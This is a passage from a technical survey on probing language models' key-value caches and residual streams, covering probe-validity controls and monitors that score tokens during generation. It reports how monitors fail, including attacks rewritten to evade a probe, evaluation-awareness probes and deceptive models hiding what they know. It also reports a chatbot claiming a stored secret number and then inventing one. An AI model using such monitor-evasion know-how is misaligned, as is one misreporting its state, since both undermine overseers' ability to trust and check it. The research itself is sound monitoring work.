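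Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, trained models to reason in blocks, write a short summary of each, and continue from the summaries alone after the program removes the blocks from the cache. The summaries' keys and values are not recomputed, so they may still contain information from the deleted blocks. To test this, the researchers kept each summary's wording but recomputed its keys and values without the block. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

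Part of that fall may come from unfamiliarity, since the model was trained on summaries whose cache was computed from the full block, not on recomputed ones. But a second experiment confirms that the cache contains the information. Kontonis and colleagues hid a random five-digit passcode in one block and trained a small neural network to predict the digits from the keys and values of a summary. Chance accuracy is 10% per digit.

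| Summary probed | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Of the block with the passcode | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Of the next block, after deletion of the first | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| Of the block before the passcode | chance | chance |

The second summary could not attend to the passcode, so any information it carried about the passcode had to come through the first summary's cache. This is one of the few experiments to probe keys and values directly for content missing from the text. The researchers used a nonlinear probe and did not run the same test on residual vectors, so the results don't show that keys and values are the better place to look. The accuracies also measure only what a probe can recover, and the model had no need for the passcode.

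Engineers who reuse caches have run into similar leaks. During the development of *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a test suite for such reuse, a name from an earlier part of a prompt occasionally reappeared in an answer, even though the developers had kept only the cache of a later passage. A cache can also carry one model's way of handling instructions over to another. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026), a base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0% with its own cache, usually repeating the question. With the cache that the finished model had built from the same prompt, it scored 91% on texts of 2,000 tokens.

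*Latent Introspection* injects a concept into the cache that no version of the text contained. In the experiment described earlier, an explanatory document made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B far more likely to report an injected concept, but raised its false alarms only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

The more convincing result is that the model could partly tell which concept the researchers had injected. They gave it a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the one it picked. Perfect identification would give $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, and guessing would give zero. The model scored 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. The best of 24 combinations of question and background text reached 1.66 bits. Even with that prompt, the model identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

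Most controls are evidence against injection simply making the model more likely to answer "yes". Injection moved the answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 points, and random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect. But injection moved the answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points. Results also varied a lot between models. The explanatory document cut the average of Llama-3.3-70B's hit rate and correct-rejection rate from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

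None of this required reading the cache. The logit lens, applied to the residual stream at the answer position, showed the probability of "yes" approaching 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropping sharply in the last two or three layers. The information travelled through the cache, but once the model was answering the question, it was easier to detect in the residual stream than in the output. However, a monitor can't count on someone asking the right question, and these measurements don't show whether the signal reaches the newest token when no one has asked.

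Models often don't seem to store a secret choice, even though they would need the cache to remember it. In five number-guessing games described in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), ChatGPT said every time that it had picked a secret number. When asked for the number later, it made up a number in four of the games and admitted in the other that it had forgotten. In a game of Hangman from *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 said that it had no word in mind. A model's statement about its own state is weak evidence, five games are very few, and nobody examined the cache. Still, a model can work out Mozart's age again from the question, but it can't recover a random choice that it never stored.

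### Reasoning in vectors

Some models can reason without writing words or filler. CODI trains a model to feed its last hidden state back in as the next input for a fixed number of steps before it answers. A version of Llama-3.2-1B trained this way with six steps scored 41.6% on school maths problems, compared with 36.7% when the same model answered directly and 42.1% when it reasoned in words.

In one problem, a team starts with three members and recruits five more, and then each member recruits two others. The model needs 3 + 5 = 8 and then 8 × 2 = 16 to reach the answer, 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. To test whether the model used these values, researchers replaced the vectors with averages from other problems. Replacing the third or fifth vector with an average from problems with different intermediate values clearly lowered accuracy. Averages from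 problems with the same values did not lower it, and neither kind of average mattered at the other positions.

The researchers also tested whether the model could answer using the vectors without the numbers in the prompt. They blurred those numbers by averaging the model's activations over many versions of each problem, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Putting the original vectors back raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but vectors with the wrong values did not help.

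So the answers depend on results the model never writes. But the experiment doesn't isolate the cache, because replacing a vector changes both the input to that step and the keys and values computed from it. The model is also small, and the problems all came from 20 templates. CODI trains the model to match its own written reasoning, which may make the vectors unusually easy to interpret.

### Why replacing the prompt's cache can do so little

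In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) found that a model can lose much of its prompt's cached content and still answer correctly. They let the model read a problem and generate some tokens, then replaced the prompt's keys and values from a chosen layer upward. The replacements came from a prompt with the same chat formatting but only the letter "a" as the user's text. For comparison, they set the same entries to zero instead.

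Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, normally solved 90% of a sample of GSM8K problems. It still solved 88% when its cache from layer 30 upward was replaced with the blank prompt's, even right at the start of the answer. Using zeros instead cut this to 48%. When the replacement began at layer 27, accuracy reached 87% if the model had first generated 25 tokens, but with zeros it had to generate about 170 tokens first to reach the same accuracy. Replacing nearly all layers from the start made accuracy collapse with either the blank prompt's cache or zeros. Models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families showed the same pattern.

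The gap between blanks and zeros suggests that the upper layers need something ordinary to attend to. It may be the attention sink at the first token, which the blank prompt keeps and zeroing removes. The experiment did not separate the sink's effect from that of other parts of the formatting.

These results are compatible with the transplants at filler tokens, because the two experiments leave different parts of the original cache unchanged. A swap from layer 30 upward leaves 30 layers of the real prompt's cache in place, and every new token can read the problem there. Li found that the decision is fixed at the deciding token about three-quarters of the way through the network, which would be around layer 27 in a model of this size. A swap above that point may come after the model has read the necessary information. Brauer and colleagues, by contrast, replaced every layer at the dots, so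 none of the original result remained there.

The GSM8K problems also let the model write out its reasoning. After 25 tokens it may already have restated the relevant numbers, and the swap did not change the keys and values of generated text. With filler tokens, the model has no such text to draw on and must answer immediately. Li's comparison with and without a chain of thought also suggests that this difference matters.

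The effect of a swap also depends on what replaces the original cache. A cache from a blank prompt only removes information, while one from a donor question also supplies a specific wrong answer. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues tested this with programming problems. When the swap extended into the lower layers, the model needed the fewest tokens of its own answer to recover from a blank cache and the most to recover from the cache of an unrelated kind of problem.

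Later reasoning should therefore depend on an unwritten result when it still needs that result, no other copy remains in the intact layers or tokens, and too little computation is left to recompute it. Replacing the filler positions with blanks at different layers would test this more directly than comparing two sets of experiments on different models and tasks. If the account is right, the blanks should do little damage in the top layers but much more in lower layers, even with the question intact.

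## Is the decoded information used, and how to compare probes fairly

The transplants at filler tokens replaced whole keys and values, so they show that a model uses something at those positions. A probe reads only one direction within a vector, and the model may not use that direction even if the probe is always right. A value probe that is more accurate than a residual-stream probe may therefore be decoding information that never affects the output. Its higher accuracy may also come from the wording of the prompts or from how the researcher fitted the two probes.

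### Stored, reachable and used

*Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2026) distinguishes between retention, accessibility and utilisation. Information is retained if it is still in the cache, accessible if later queries can reach it through attention, and utilised if it affects what the model generates. For example, the codes that Oskin hid in long documents were still in the cache when the models failed to find them from a description, so they were retained but not accessible. Information can also be accessible but not utilised, as when a model attends to the right passage but writes something else.

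To study the differences, they deleted parts of the cache in five Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered questions on seven synthetic tasks, which used invented names so that the models could not answer from memory. The texts ranged from 32-word biographies to passages of over a thousand words in which the answer lay at the end of a chain of linked entities. In one task, the question used the wrong pronoun for a person, and the correct answer was "I don't know".

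On the biographies, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B kept F1 scores (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) above 90 out of 100 until about 40% of the cache was deleted. Near 90% deletion, all five models began to invent answers much more often. The "Global Eviction Ratio", the share of the answer's tokens that the program had deleted in every head, also rose. The model still has some access to a token as long as one head keeps it.

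Ordinary probability would produce something similar to the failure that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues call a phase transition. If each of eight heads independently keeps a token with probability $p$, at least one keeps it with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. That is 99.6% when half the cache is deleted, 94% at 70% deletion and 57% at 90%. They did not test deletion above 90%, so we can't tell from their results whether the transition is sudden or the curve just keeps getting steeper.

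They then trained linear probes to predict the category of the correct answer, such as person, organisation or location. Probe scores dropped substantially under moderate compression, even though the models still answered mostly correctly. Near 90% compression, scores for some categories stayed high even though the models were inventing answers. Probe scores therefore did not reliably indicate whether the models answered correctly.

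Both mismatches are weaker evidence than they seem. The answer to a question that begins with "who" is a person, so a probe can predict the category even if the answer itself isn't encoded. The probes also read pooled residual vectors, so they don't measure what the surviving keys and values contain.

### Recoverable content and the effect of deleting it

In *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured retention and utilisation on the same cache entries in two vision-language models that answered questions about text in photographs. Gemma-4-12B takes image patches directly into the language model, while InternVL3.5-8B has a separate image encoder.

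The researchers divided each image into 16 regions. To measure retention, they trained a small network to redraw the image from its keys and values in the first layer. They scored each region by how much this drawing improved on one made from shuffled entries. To measure utilisation, they blocked attention to one region's entries and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. They also recorded how much attention each region received from the question's words.

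They ranked the regions within each image and correlated the rankings, adjusting for texture and position and, for retention, also for attention. The table gives the results on 72 held-out images, with 95% intervals.

| Correlation with the effect of blocking a region | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable image content | −0.009 (−0.076 to 0.057) | −0.052 (−0.113 to 0.010) |
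| Attention from the question | 0.113 (0.044 to 0.182) | 0.120 (0.053 to 0.183) |

Regions that were easier to redraw did not matter more to the answer. Attention better predicted how much a region mattered, but it explained only about 1% of the variation.

Deleting several regions at once produced a similar pattern. Gemma normally answered 66% of the questions correctly. Deleting half the regions lowered its score to 56% when they were the least-attended ones, 40% when they had the most recoverable content after the same adjustments, and 33% when they were chosen at random. On log-probability, the main measure, deleting the regions with the most recoverable content did not differ reliably from deleting random ones. At the larger budgets, deleting individual tokens with more recoverable content did somewhat less harm than deleting random tokens.

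Zhou and colleagues conclude that recoverable pixel content is not a useful sign of what the model needs. But blocking one region misses information that is duplicated in other regions, and blocking the whole image did far more damage than blocking a typical region. The two models' rankings of useful regions also correlated at only 0.12, which suggests that the measure is noisy and that the true correlations could be larger.

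The result applies only partly to knowledge probes. Image reconstruction is scored on every detail in the image, and most of those details are irrelevant to any one question. A truth probe tests for a single property, which the model is more likely to use.

### Directions that the model ignores

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested single properties in transformers with two layers and one head per layer. The models completed sequences of nested brackets, such as "([{}])", which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. Linear probes on the residual stream partly recovered nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 in the harder versions of the task. Removing the probe's directions did not reduce accuracy in those versions. Blocking attention to the bracket that needed closing cut accuracy on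 distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking attention to a random token.

The models may still have used nesting depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on queries and keys instead, they found signs that attention weights depend on the same information. An ablation may change nothing because it targets the wrong place or leaves another copy of the information intact.

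In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer factual questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its residual vector into features. They ranked the features once by alignment with the probe's weights and once by how strongly each one influenced the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

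Deleting features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number of features changed 6% when they came only from the probe's list and 1% when they were random. On statements that the researchers had not used for the rankings, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. The random features are a weak comparison because deleting them hardly changed the model's predictions. Nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False", so the deletion did not make the model more honest.

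A monitor can work with a direction that the model doesn't use, as long as the direction correlates with the property in the text being monitored. A model may also know something that a particular prompt gives it no reason to use. But without evidence of use, a researcher has to rule out that the probe is detecting only the prompt's wording rather than something the model has worked out.

### Probes that track the prompt

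A probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored separated the two conditions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When its developer removed a single tag from the prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.50, while removing a random stretch of the same length made little difference. Deleting the probe's direction from the model's activations did not remove the behaviour it was supposed to explain. The developer concluded that the probe tracked the prompt's text.

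But the tag was also how the model could tell it was being monitored, so a probe for a real belief would have dropped to chance too. A better test would be to state the same fact in different words.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and context separately. Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, such a probe labelled 94.5% of chat requests as evaluations after a model rewrote them in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. Training on both formats in both classes reduced this to 7.2%. But all the chat requests, rewritten or not, came from one collection, so the improved probe may have learned to recognise that collection.

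### Controls for a fair comparison

Published comparisons of probe sites do not rule out most of these explanations. A direct comparison of keys and values with the residual stream would need the following controls.

| Control | False conclusion that it prevents |
|---|---|
| Same layer and token positions for every probe | Values contain more, when their probe merely covered a better layer or more tokens |
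| Normalised residual vector as the baseline | The value matrix helped, when removing differences in vector length did |
| Random projection of that vector to the size of the value | The value matrix selects relevant information, when any smaller input would have reduced overfitting |
| Equal tuning and layer selection | One site is better, when it had more attempts or a more suitable penalty |
| Classifier trained on the text alone | The probe reveals the model's internal state, when the wording gives away the label |
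| Test data from other distributions | The probe detects the property, when it detects a feature of one data set |
| Ablation or patching along the probe's direction | The model uses the information, when it is only decodable |

Matching layers requires care with numbering. In their layer-by-layer comparison, Zhang and colleagues paired each layer's values with the hidden state that leaves the layer instead of the one that enters it. Recomputing the values from the saved residual vectors, as Qasim and colleagues did, would reveal this mismatch.

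A fair comparison also has to account for pooling. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares probes that read only the last token with probes that pool over all tokens. Last-token probes were significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse, but some of the pooled probes used a direction fitted at the last token, which put them at a disadvantage. *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 ways to pool, so "averaged over the text" does not fully describe a probe.

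For the random projection, the researcher draws a random 4,096 × 1,024 matrix with perpendicular columns of length one and multiplies the normalised residual vector by it. A single matrix could be lucky, so *Beyond Compression* (2026), which studies vision models, averages results over 20 of them. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) proves that a random projection from $d$ to $k$ dimensions keeps about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the margin, which for values in Llama-3.1-8B is

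$$\sqrt{1{,}024 / 4{,}096} = 0.5$$

If the noise is equally large in every direction, halving the distance between two classes could lower the best possible AUROC from 0.98 to 0.86. When labels are scarce, the smaller probe may gain more from reduced overfitting than it loses from the shorter distance. If probes on values do better than probes on the random projections, the value matrix has probably kept more of the relevant directions than expected by chance.

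Because the vectors differ in scale, tuning probes equally means giving each site its own regularisation penalty, chosen from an equally wide range on the same validation data. *Why2Speak* (2026) selects layers by nested cross-validation, using only the training part of each split. Control tasks, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes, check for memorisation by giving each word a random label. If one site's probe does much better on those labels than the others, it has more room to memorise, and its score on the real task should count for less.

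*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows that small choices in a probing pipeline can substantially affect its scores. Noël wrote 12 versions of a pipeline for evaluation awareness. All fit the same published description but differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, about ten times as much as differences between the models. Resampling the test questions also moved the best layer across 26% of the network in a typical model and 83% in the worst case. Reporting scores at every layer is therefore more informative than reporting only the best layer for each site.

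Picking the best layer, like picking the best head, raises the score that a meaningless probe can reach. The published scores that Noël examined measure the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at the best layer. Directions built with scrambled labels reached between 70% and 116% of those scores. The right baseline is therefore a probe built with scrambled labels and selected the same way, rather than 0.5.

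Another, more basic problem with Noël's test data is that a classifier that only counted words separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by measuring how much a probe improves on the stronger of two baselines, one that always guesses the most common label and one that classifies the prompt's text. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-based classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe for Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B. A difference between probes at two sites means little when both outperform a text classifier by such small margins.

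A text baseline can also strengthen the case for a probe. *Why2Speak* reports that probes for a model's decision to intervene barely outperformed a prompt-text baseline before the model reasoned, but clearly outperformed it afterwards. The model had evidently computed something while reasoning, although its written reasoning may also have revealed the decision.

Testing a probe on a new distribution takes more than new questions. Noël built directions from 36 combinations of prompt wordings. Two directions built from different questions with the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but the average similarity between directions built with different wordings was 0.37. The test data should therefore vary in wording, format and source, and a claim that one site is better should hold across those variations.

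### Removing or swapping what the probe reads

To test for use, a researcher can remove the probe's direction from the cached values and let the model continue. With $\hat w$ for the probe's weights scaled to length one, the new value is

$$v_j' = v_j - (v_j \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

Patching instead supplies the amount found in a donor run with the opposite label:

$$v_j' = v_j + \big((v_j^{\text{donor}} - v_j)\cdot \hat w\big)\,\hat w$$

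If the output moves towards the donor's answer, the model uses something along that direction. Tiwari and colleagues also checked that the model still gave a valid answer after each deletion, because an intervention that breaks the model's output can look like evidence of use.

Removing one direction can leave part of the information behind. Suppose a value vector is $(s + n,\ n)$, where $s$ is the property and $n$ is unrelated variation. A probe with weights $(1, -1)$ reads $s$ exactly. Removing its direction leaves both entries equal to $n + s/2$, so a new probe could still detect $s$, though less clearly. Researchers should fit a new probe after each removal and, if it still detects the property, remove its direction too.

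Where the direction is removed also affects the comparison. Removing a direction from the cached values changes only what later tokens receive through attention at that layer. Removing one from the residual stream also affects the current prediction and all later layers, so it will often hurt performance more, regardless of which probe is better. Removing the residual probe's direction only from the input to the value matrix makes the comparison fair. For a key probe, the test is to remove the direction from the keys and check whether the attention pattern changes.

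Removing any direction destroys some information, so the effect of removing a probe's direction should be compared with the effect of removing random ones. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing random directions had only 0.7% of the effect of removing the same number of chosen ones. But the chosen directions made up a much larger share of the residual vector. A stricter control would use random directions that make up as large a share of it as the probe's direction.

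### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to detect false statements from layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and has 4,500 labelled statements for training. One probe takes as input the values averaged over all tokens, and the other takes the raw residual vector at the last token. Neither probe has a penalty on its weights. On held-out statements, the value probe scores 0.86 and the residual probe 0.76, so the researcher concludes that false statements are easier to detect from values. A colleague then adds the missing baselines.

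| What the probe reads | Entries | AUROC (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw residual vector, last token | 4,096 | 0.76 |
| Normalised residual vector, last token | 4,096 | 0.77 |
| Normalised residual vector, average over tokens | 4,096 | 0.81 |
| The same average, randomly projected (mean of 20) | 1,024 | 0.85 |
| Values, average over tokens | 1,024 | 0.86 |

Normalisation accounts for one point of the ten-point gap, pooling for four and the number of entries for another four. The scores of the 20 random projections range from 0.83 to 0.87, so the remaining point is not evidence that the value matrix did better than a random projection. The large probes did badly because they overfitted the training statements. With a well-chosen penalty, the probe on the averaged residual vector reaches 0.87 without any projection.

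If the random projections had scored only 0.80, we could have credited the value matrix with keeping relevant directions. That would be a practical reason to probe values when labels are scarce or only the cache is available, but the penalised residual probe would still match the value probes. If a classifier that counts words scored 0.84 on the same statements, the best of these probes would score only three points higher than a method that uses the text alone.

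## What to read when monitoring a model as it generates

A monitor that runs during generation has to score each token soon after the model produces it. It can read the newest residual vector with almost no extra computation. For earlier positions, it has to use the key-value cache, vectors saved separately, or its own earlier scores. How much it needs those positions depends on what residual-stream probes already detect.

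### Answers that the model has not written yet

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested how early a reasoning model's final answer becomes readable. They used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) on multiple-choice questions with four options. At each step of the written reasoning, they compared three ways of predicting the final answer:

- An attention probe read one layer's residual vectors at every token so far.
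- The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model pick an option at once, which they call forced answering.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option the model had settled on, or "N/A" if the text didn't reveal one.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the text monitor took longer to catch up. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. For R1, the accuracy curves of the probe and the text monitor differed in slope by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with slope differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

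In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux answers, the probe on R1 was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. Reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations appeared less than half as often in those answers as in the rest. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use on MMLU-Redux by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy.

The early gap shows that the written reasoning had not yet revealed the answer, but a monitor may not need internal access to predict it. The "N/A" option discouraged Gemini from working out the answer itself. On easy questions, Gemini could probably have guessed many of R1's answers from the question alone.

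Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance across layers and positions, while the attention probe, which read many positions, worked throughout the second half of R1's layers. Both kinds of probe read the residual stream, so the attention probe did better because of the number of positions it read and the way it pooled tokens.

Probing a single token can be enough when its position is fixed. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave yes-or-no questions to five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their probe read the residual vector at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning began, and predicted the model's final answer. The table averages their results over the five models.

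| Task | Probe AUROC | Accuracy gained by reasoning in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging sports statements | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

The models may work out the logic answers while writing, as Cox and colleagues say, but that would not fully explain the probes' weak result on logic. Writing helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes did far better. Gemma 2 9B, which gained the most from writing on logic (24 points), also had the best logic probe, at 0.88.

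They also tested whether the models use the probe's direction. Adding it to the residual stream at every generated token flipped answers more often than adding a random perpendicular direction of the same length. In one case, the steered model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The conclusion followed from the argument, so a text monitor would have to check the facts to catch the error.

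A live monitor rarely has such a fixed position to read. The signal may appear at any token, and it may have faded from the newest residual vector by the time the monitor reads it, as happens with conclusions stored at punctuation marks. The monitor can cover earlier tokens in several ways, none of which requires a probe on keys or values.

### Running sums

The cheapest way is to update a summary at every token and discard the vector. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, worked out how to do this for an attention probe, which at first sight needs all the past vectors to compute its weights. Let $y_j$ be the residual vector at token $j$ after a small trained network has processed it. One head of the probe computes two numbers from it, an attention score $s_j = q \cdot y_j$ and a piece of evidence $r_j = w \cdot y_j$, and averages the evidence:

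$$A_n = \frac{\sum_{j \le n} e^{s_j}\, r_j}{\sum_{j \le n} e^{s_j}}$$

With $Z_n$ for the denominator, the next token changes the average to

$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{s_{n+1}}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{e^{s_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}\,\big(r_{n+1} - A_n\big)$$

Suppose $Z_n$ is 4 and the average so far is 0.1. A new token with $e^{s} = 12$ and evidence of 0.9 raises $Z$ to 16, so the token gets three-quarters of the weight and the average rises to 0.7. However long the text is, the monitor needs to store only $A$ and the logarithm of $Z$ for each head, and the result is exactly the same as if it had stored every vector.

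This works because $q$ is the same at every token. In the model's own attention, each new token has a new query, which can give an old token more weight than before. A running sum can't do that, so it can't combine two distant details unless the model has already combined them in one residual vector.

The average also dilutes brief signals. If one suspicious token has a weight of $e^5 \approx 148$ and all the others have a weight of 1, it gets 60% of the total in a text of 100 tokens but only 1.5% in a text of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this to be a serious problem when they trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They fixed it by taking the attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeping the highest. In the example, the suspicious token gets 94% of the weight in its window, however long the text is.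 A simpler version, MultiMax, keeps only the highest piece of evidence for each head.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 100% | 0% |
| Attention probe | 92.2% | 0% |
| Attention probe, best window of ten tokens | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% |

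These figures come from a supplementary analysis that set the alarm thresholds with a different weighting of errors than the main results used. They still show how much the pooling rule matters, since all four probes read the same layer's residual vectors. In the comparison of harmful-request probes, the largest gap between sites was 12 points, on a different metric.

In the same analysis, the windowed probe missed about 70% of attacks that an automated attacker had rewritten to get past the monitor, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues recommend using a probe and a language model together. When they passed only the uncertain cases to Flash, about 8% of the total, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone. They scored user prompts rather than text the model generated, so the accuracy of these probes during generation is unknown, although the running sums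 would work the same way.

### Letting the model's attention read the cache

A monitor can also append a short question to the text and probe the model's response. The model's attention then brings the relevant cached values into the residual stream at the last token, where an ordinary probe can read the result. The method therefore uses the cache without having to learn how keys and values encode a property.

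In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI gave a version of GPT-4o passages followed by a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" They trained a linear probe on the last token's residual vector, three-quarters of the way up the network. This probe outperformed one trained without the question, most clearly when labelled examples were scarce. With enough examples, probes also outperformed the model's own yes-or-no answer, by a wide margin when the task was to spot false answers to factual questions.

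Averaging length-normalised residual vectors over the whole passage, without a question, did much worse than reading the last token. This is the opposite of the result assumed in the previous section's invented example. Neither choice of positions is reliably better, so a developer has to test both.

Tillman and Mossing, however, pasted each conversation into a new prompt as plain text and had the model process it from the start, so they did not read the live cache. The new cache was built while the model read the conversation rather than took part in it, and may lack results that the model had originally stored for its own next steps. Tillman and Mossing also warn that the question could prompt a deceptive model to hide what it knows. A probe that adds nothing to the text avoids this risk.

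Forced answering, a related technique, needs no trained probe because the model states the answer. Both methods require the monitor to choose a question and the model to be able and willing to answer it accurately.

### A temporary branch of the cache

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) did use the live cache, but to solve a different problem, the disruption that ordinary typos cause in probes that read only the last token. A typo rotated the residual vector at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, although it almost never changed the models' interpretation of the message. For comparison, the vectors at the end of two unrelated prompts differed by about 35 degrees. The disturbance fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so it mattered most when the typo was close to the position the probe read.

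Their solution, a KV-cache fork, has four steps:

1. The model reads the user's message and fills the cache as usual.
2. The program appends a fixed, generic text of about 30 tokens in a separate system block.
3. A linear probe reads the residual vector at the end of that text.
4. The program removes the added keys and values, and the model answers as if the extra text had never been there.

The probe was trained on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious messages from harmless ones, using about 168,000 examples from 29 data sets. The table gives the percentage of malicious messages the probe caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The damaged messages contained about three typos each, mostly near the end.

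| Linear probe | Clean messages | Messages with errors |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the message | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Same position, trained with similar errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| At the end of the fork | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The fork cut the loss from 12.0 points to 0.6. Probes that pooled over the whole message lost at most 0.5 points without any extra text, so the fork is not the only remedy. Pooling worked less well when the researchers put a typo in every second word. Attention and MultiMax probes then lost about 4 points, and a probe that averaged a small network's output over all tokens lost 17.

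Unfamiliar data reduced detection far more than typos did. When David and colleagues tested on data sets left out of training, the ordinary probe caught only 38.9% of malicious messages, even without typos, and the forked probe caught 47.2%. (These figures come from the seven data sets that contained both kinds of message.) A probe that catches 97% of attacks in development may therefore miss most attacks of a new kind.

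The fork is good evidence that a monitor can get useful information from a live cache without probing keys or values. However, its text is generic, so it doesn't tell the model what to look for, and David and colleagues used it once per message rather than during generation. The design would also allow a developer to put a specific question in the fork, which would combine it with Tillman and Mossing's method, but neither study tested that.

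The extra processing limits how often a monitor can run the fork. The fork's 30 extra tokens added less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for 32 requests at once. Running it after every generated token would mean processing 31 tokens for each one the user sees. Running it every 100 tokens would add 30% to the number of tokens processed, and every 1,000 would add 3%. A monitor could use a running sum for the tokens in between, and run the fork only at regular intervals or when the sum looks suspicious.

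### What it costs to keep the vectors

The main practical argument for cache probes is that the keys and values are already in memory. Gemma 3-4B gives a sense of what that is worth. It has 34 layers, each with four key-value heads of 256 entries, and a residual vector of 2,560 entries. At two bytes per number, the cache needs

$$2 \times 34 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 = 139{,}264 \text{ bytes per token}$$

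One layer's residual vector needs $2{,}560 \times 2 = 5{,}120$ bytes, and the residual vectors of all 34 layers need 174,080.

| What the program keeps | Per token | For 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values, all layers (already stored) | 139,264 bytes | 1.39 GB |
| Residual vector, all layers | 174,080 bytes | 1.74 GB |
| Residual vector, one layer | 5,120 bytes | 51 MB |
| One saved probe score | 4 bytes | 40 KB |
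| Running sums of a ten-head attention probe | none | 80 bytes in total |

Storing the residual vectors from one layer would add less than 4% to the memory needed for each conversation, while storing them from every layer would more than double it, which few operators would accept. With one layer's vectors stored, a developer who thinks of a new question partway through a conversation can run a new probe over every past token. Those vectors also contain all the information in the same layer's keys and values, except the position number.

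The cache is the better source only when the new question needs several layers whose residual vectors nobody stored. Even then, the developer can run the model over the text again and collect the vectors needed. The extra pass is too slow for a monitor that must stop an action before it happens, but acceptable for an investigation afterwards. Rerunning the model fails only when the program has deleted part of the text or edited the cache.

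If the question is chosen in advance, the saving disappears, because the monitor can score each residual vector as the model produces it and keep only the score.

### When the serving software changes the cache

A cache probe depends on how the operator stores keys and values, but most of the evidence on storage concerns the model's answers. Of the conditions below, only cache deletion has a measured effect on probes here, and those probes read the residual stream. In the deletion experiments in the previous section, the probes' accuracy fell while the models still answered most questions correctly.

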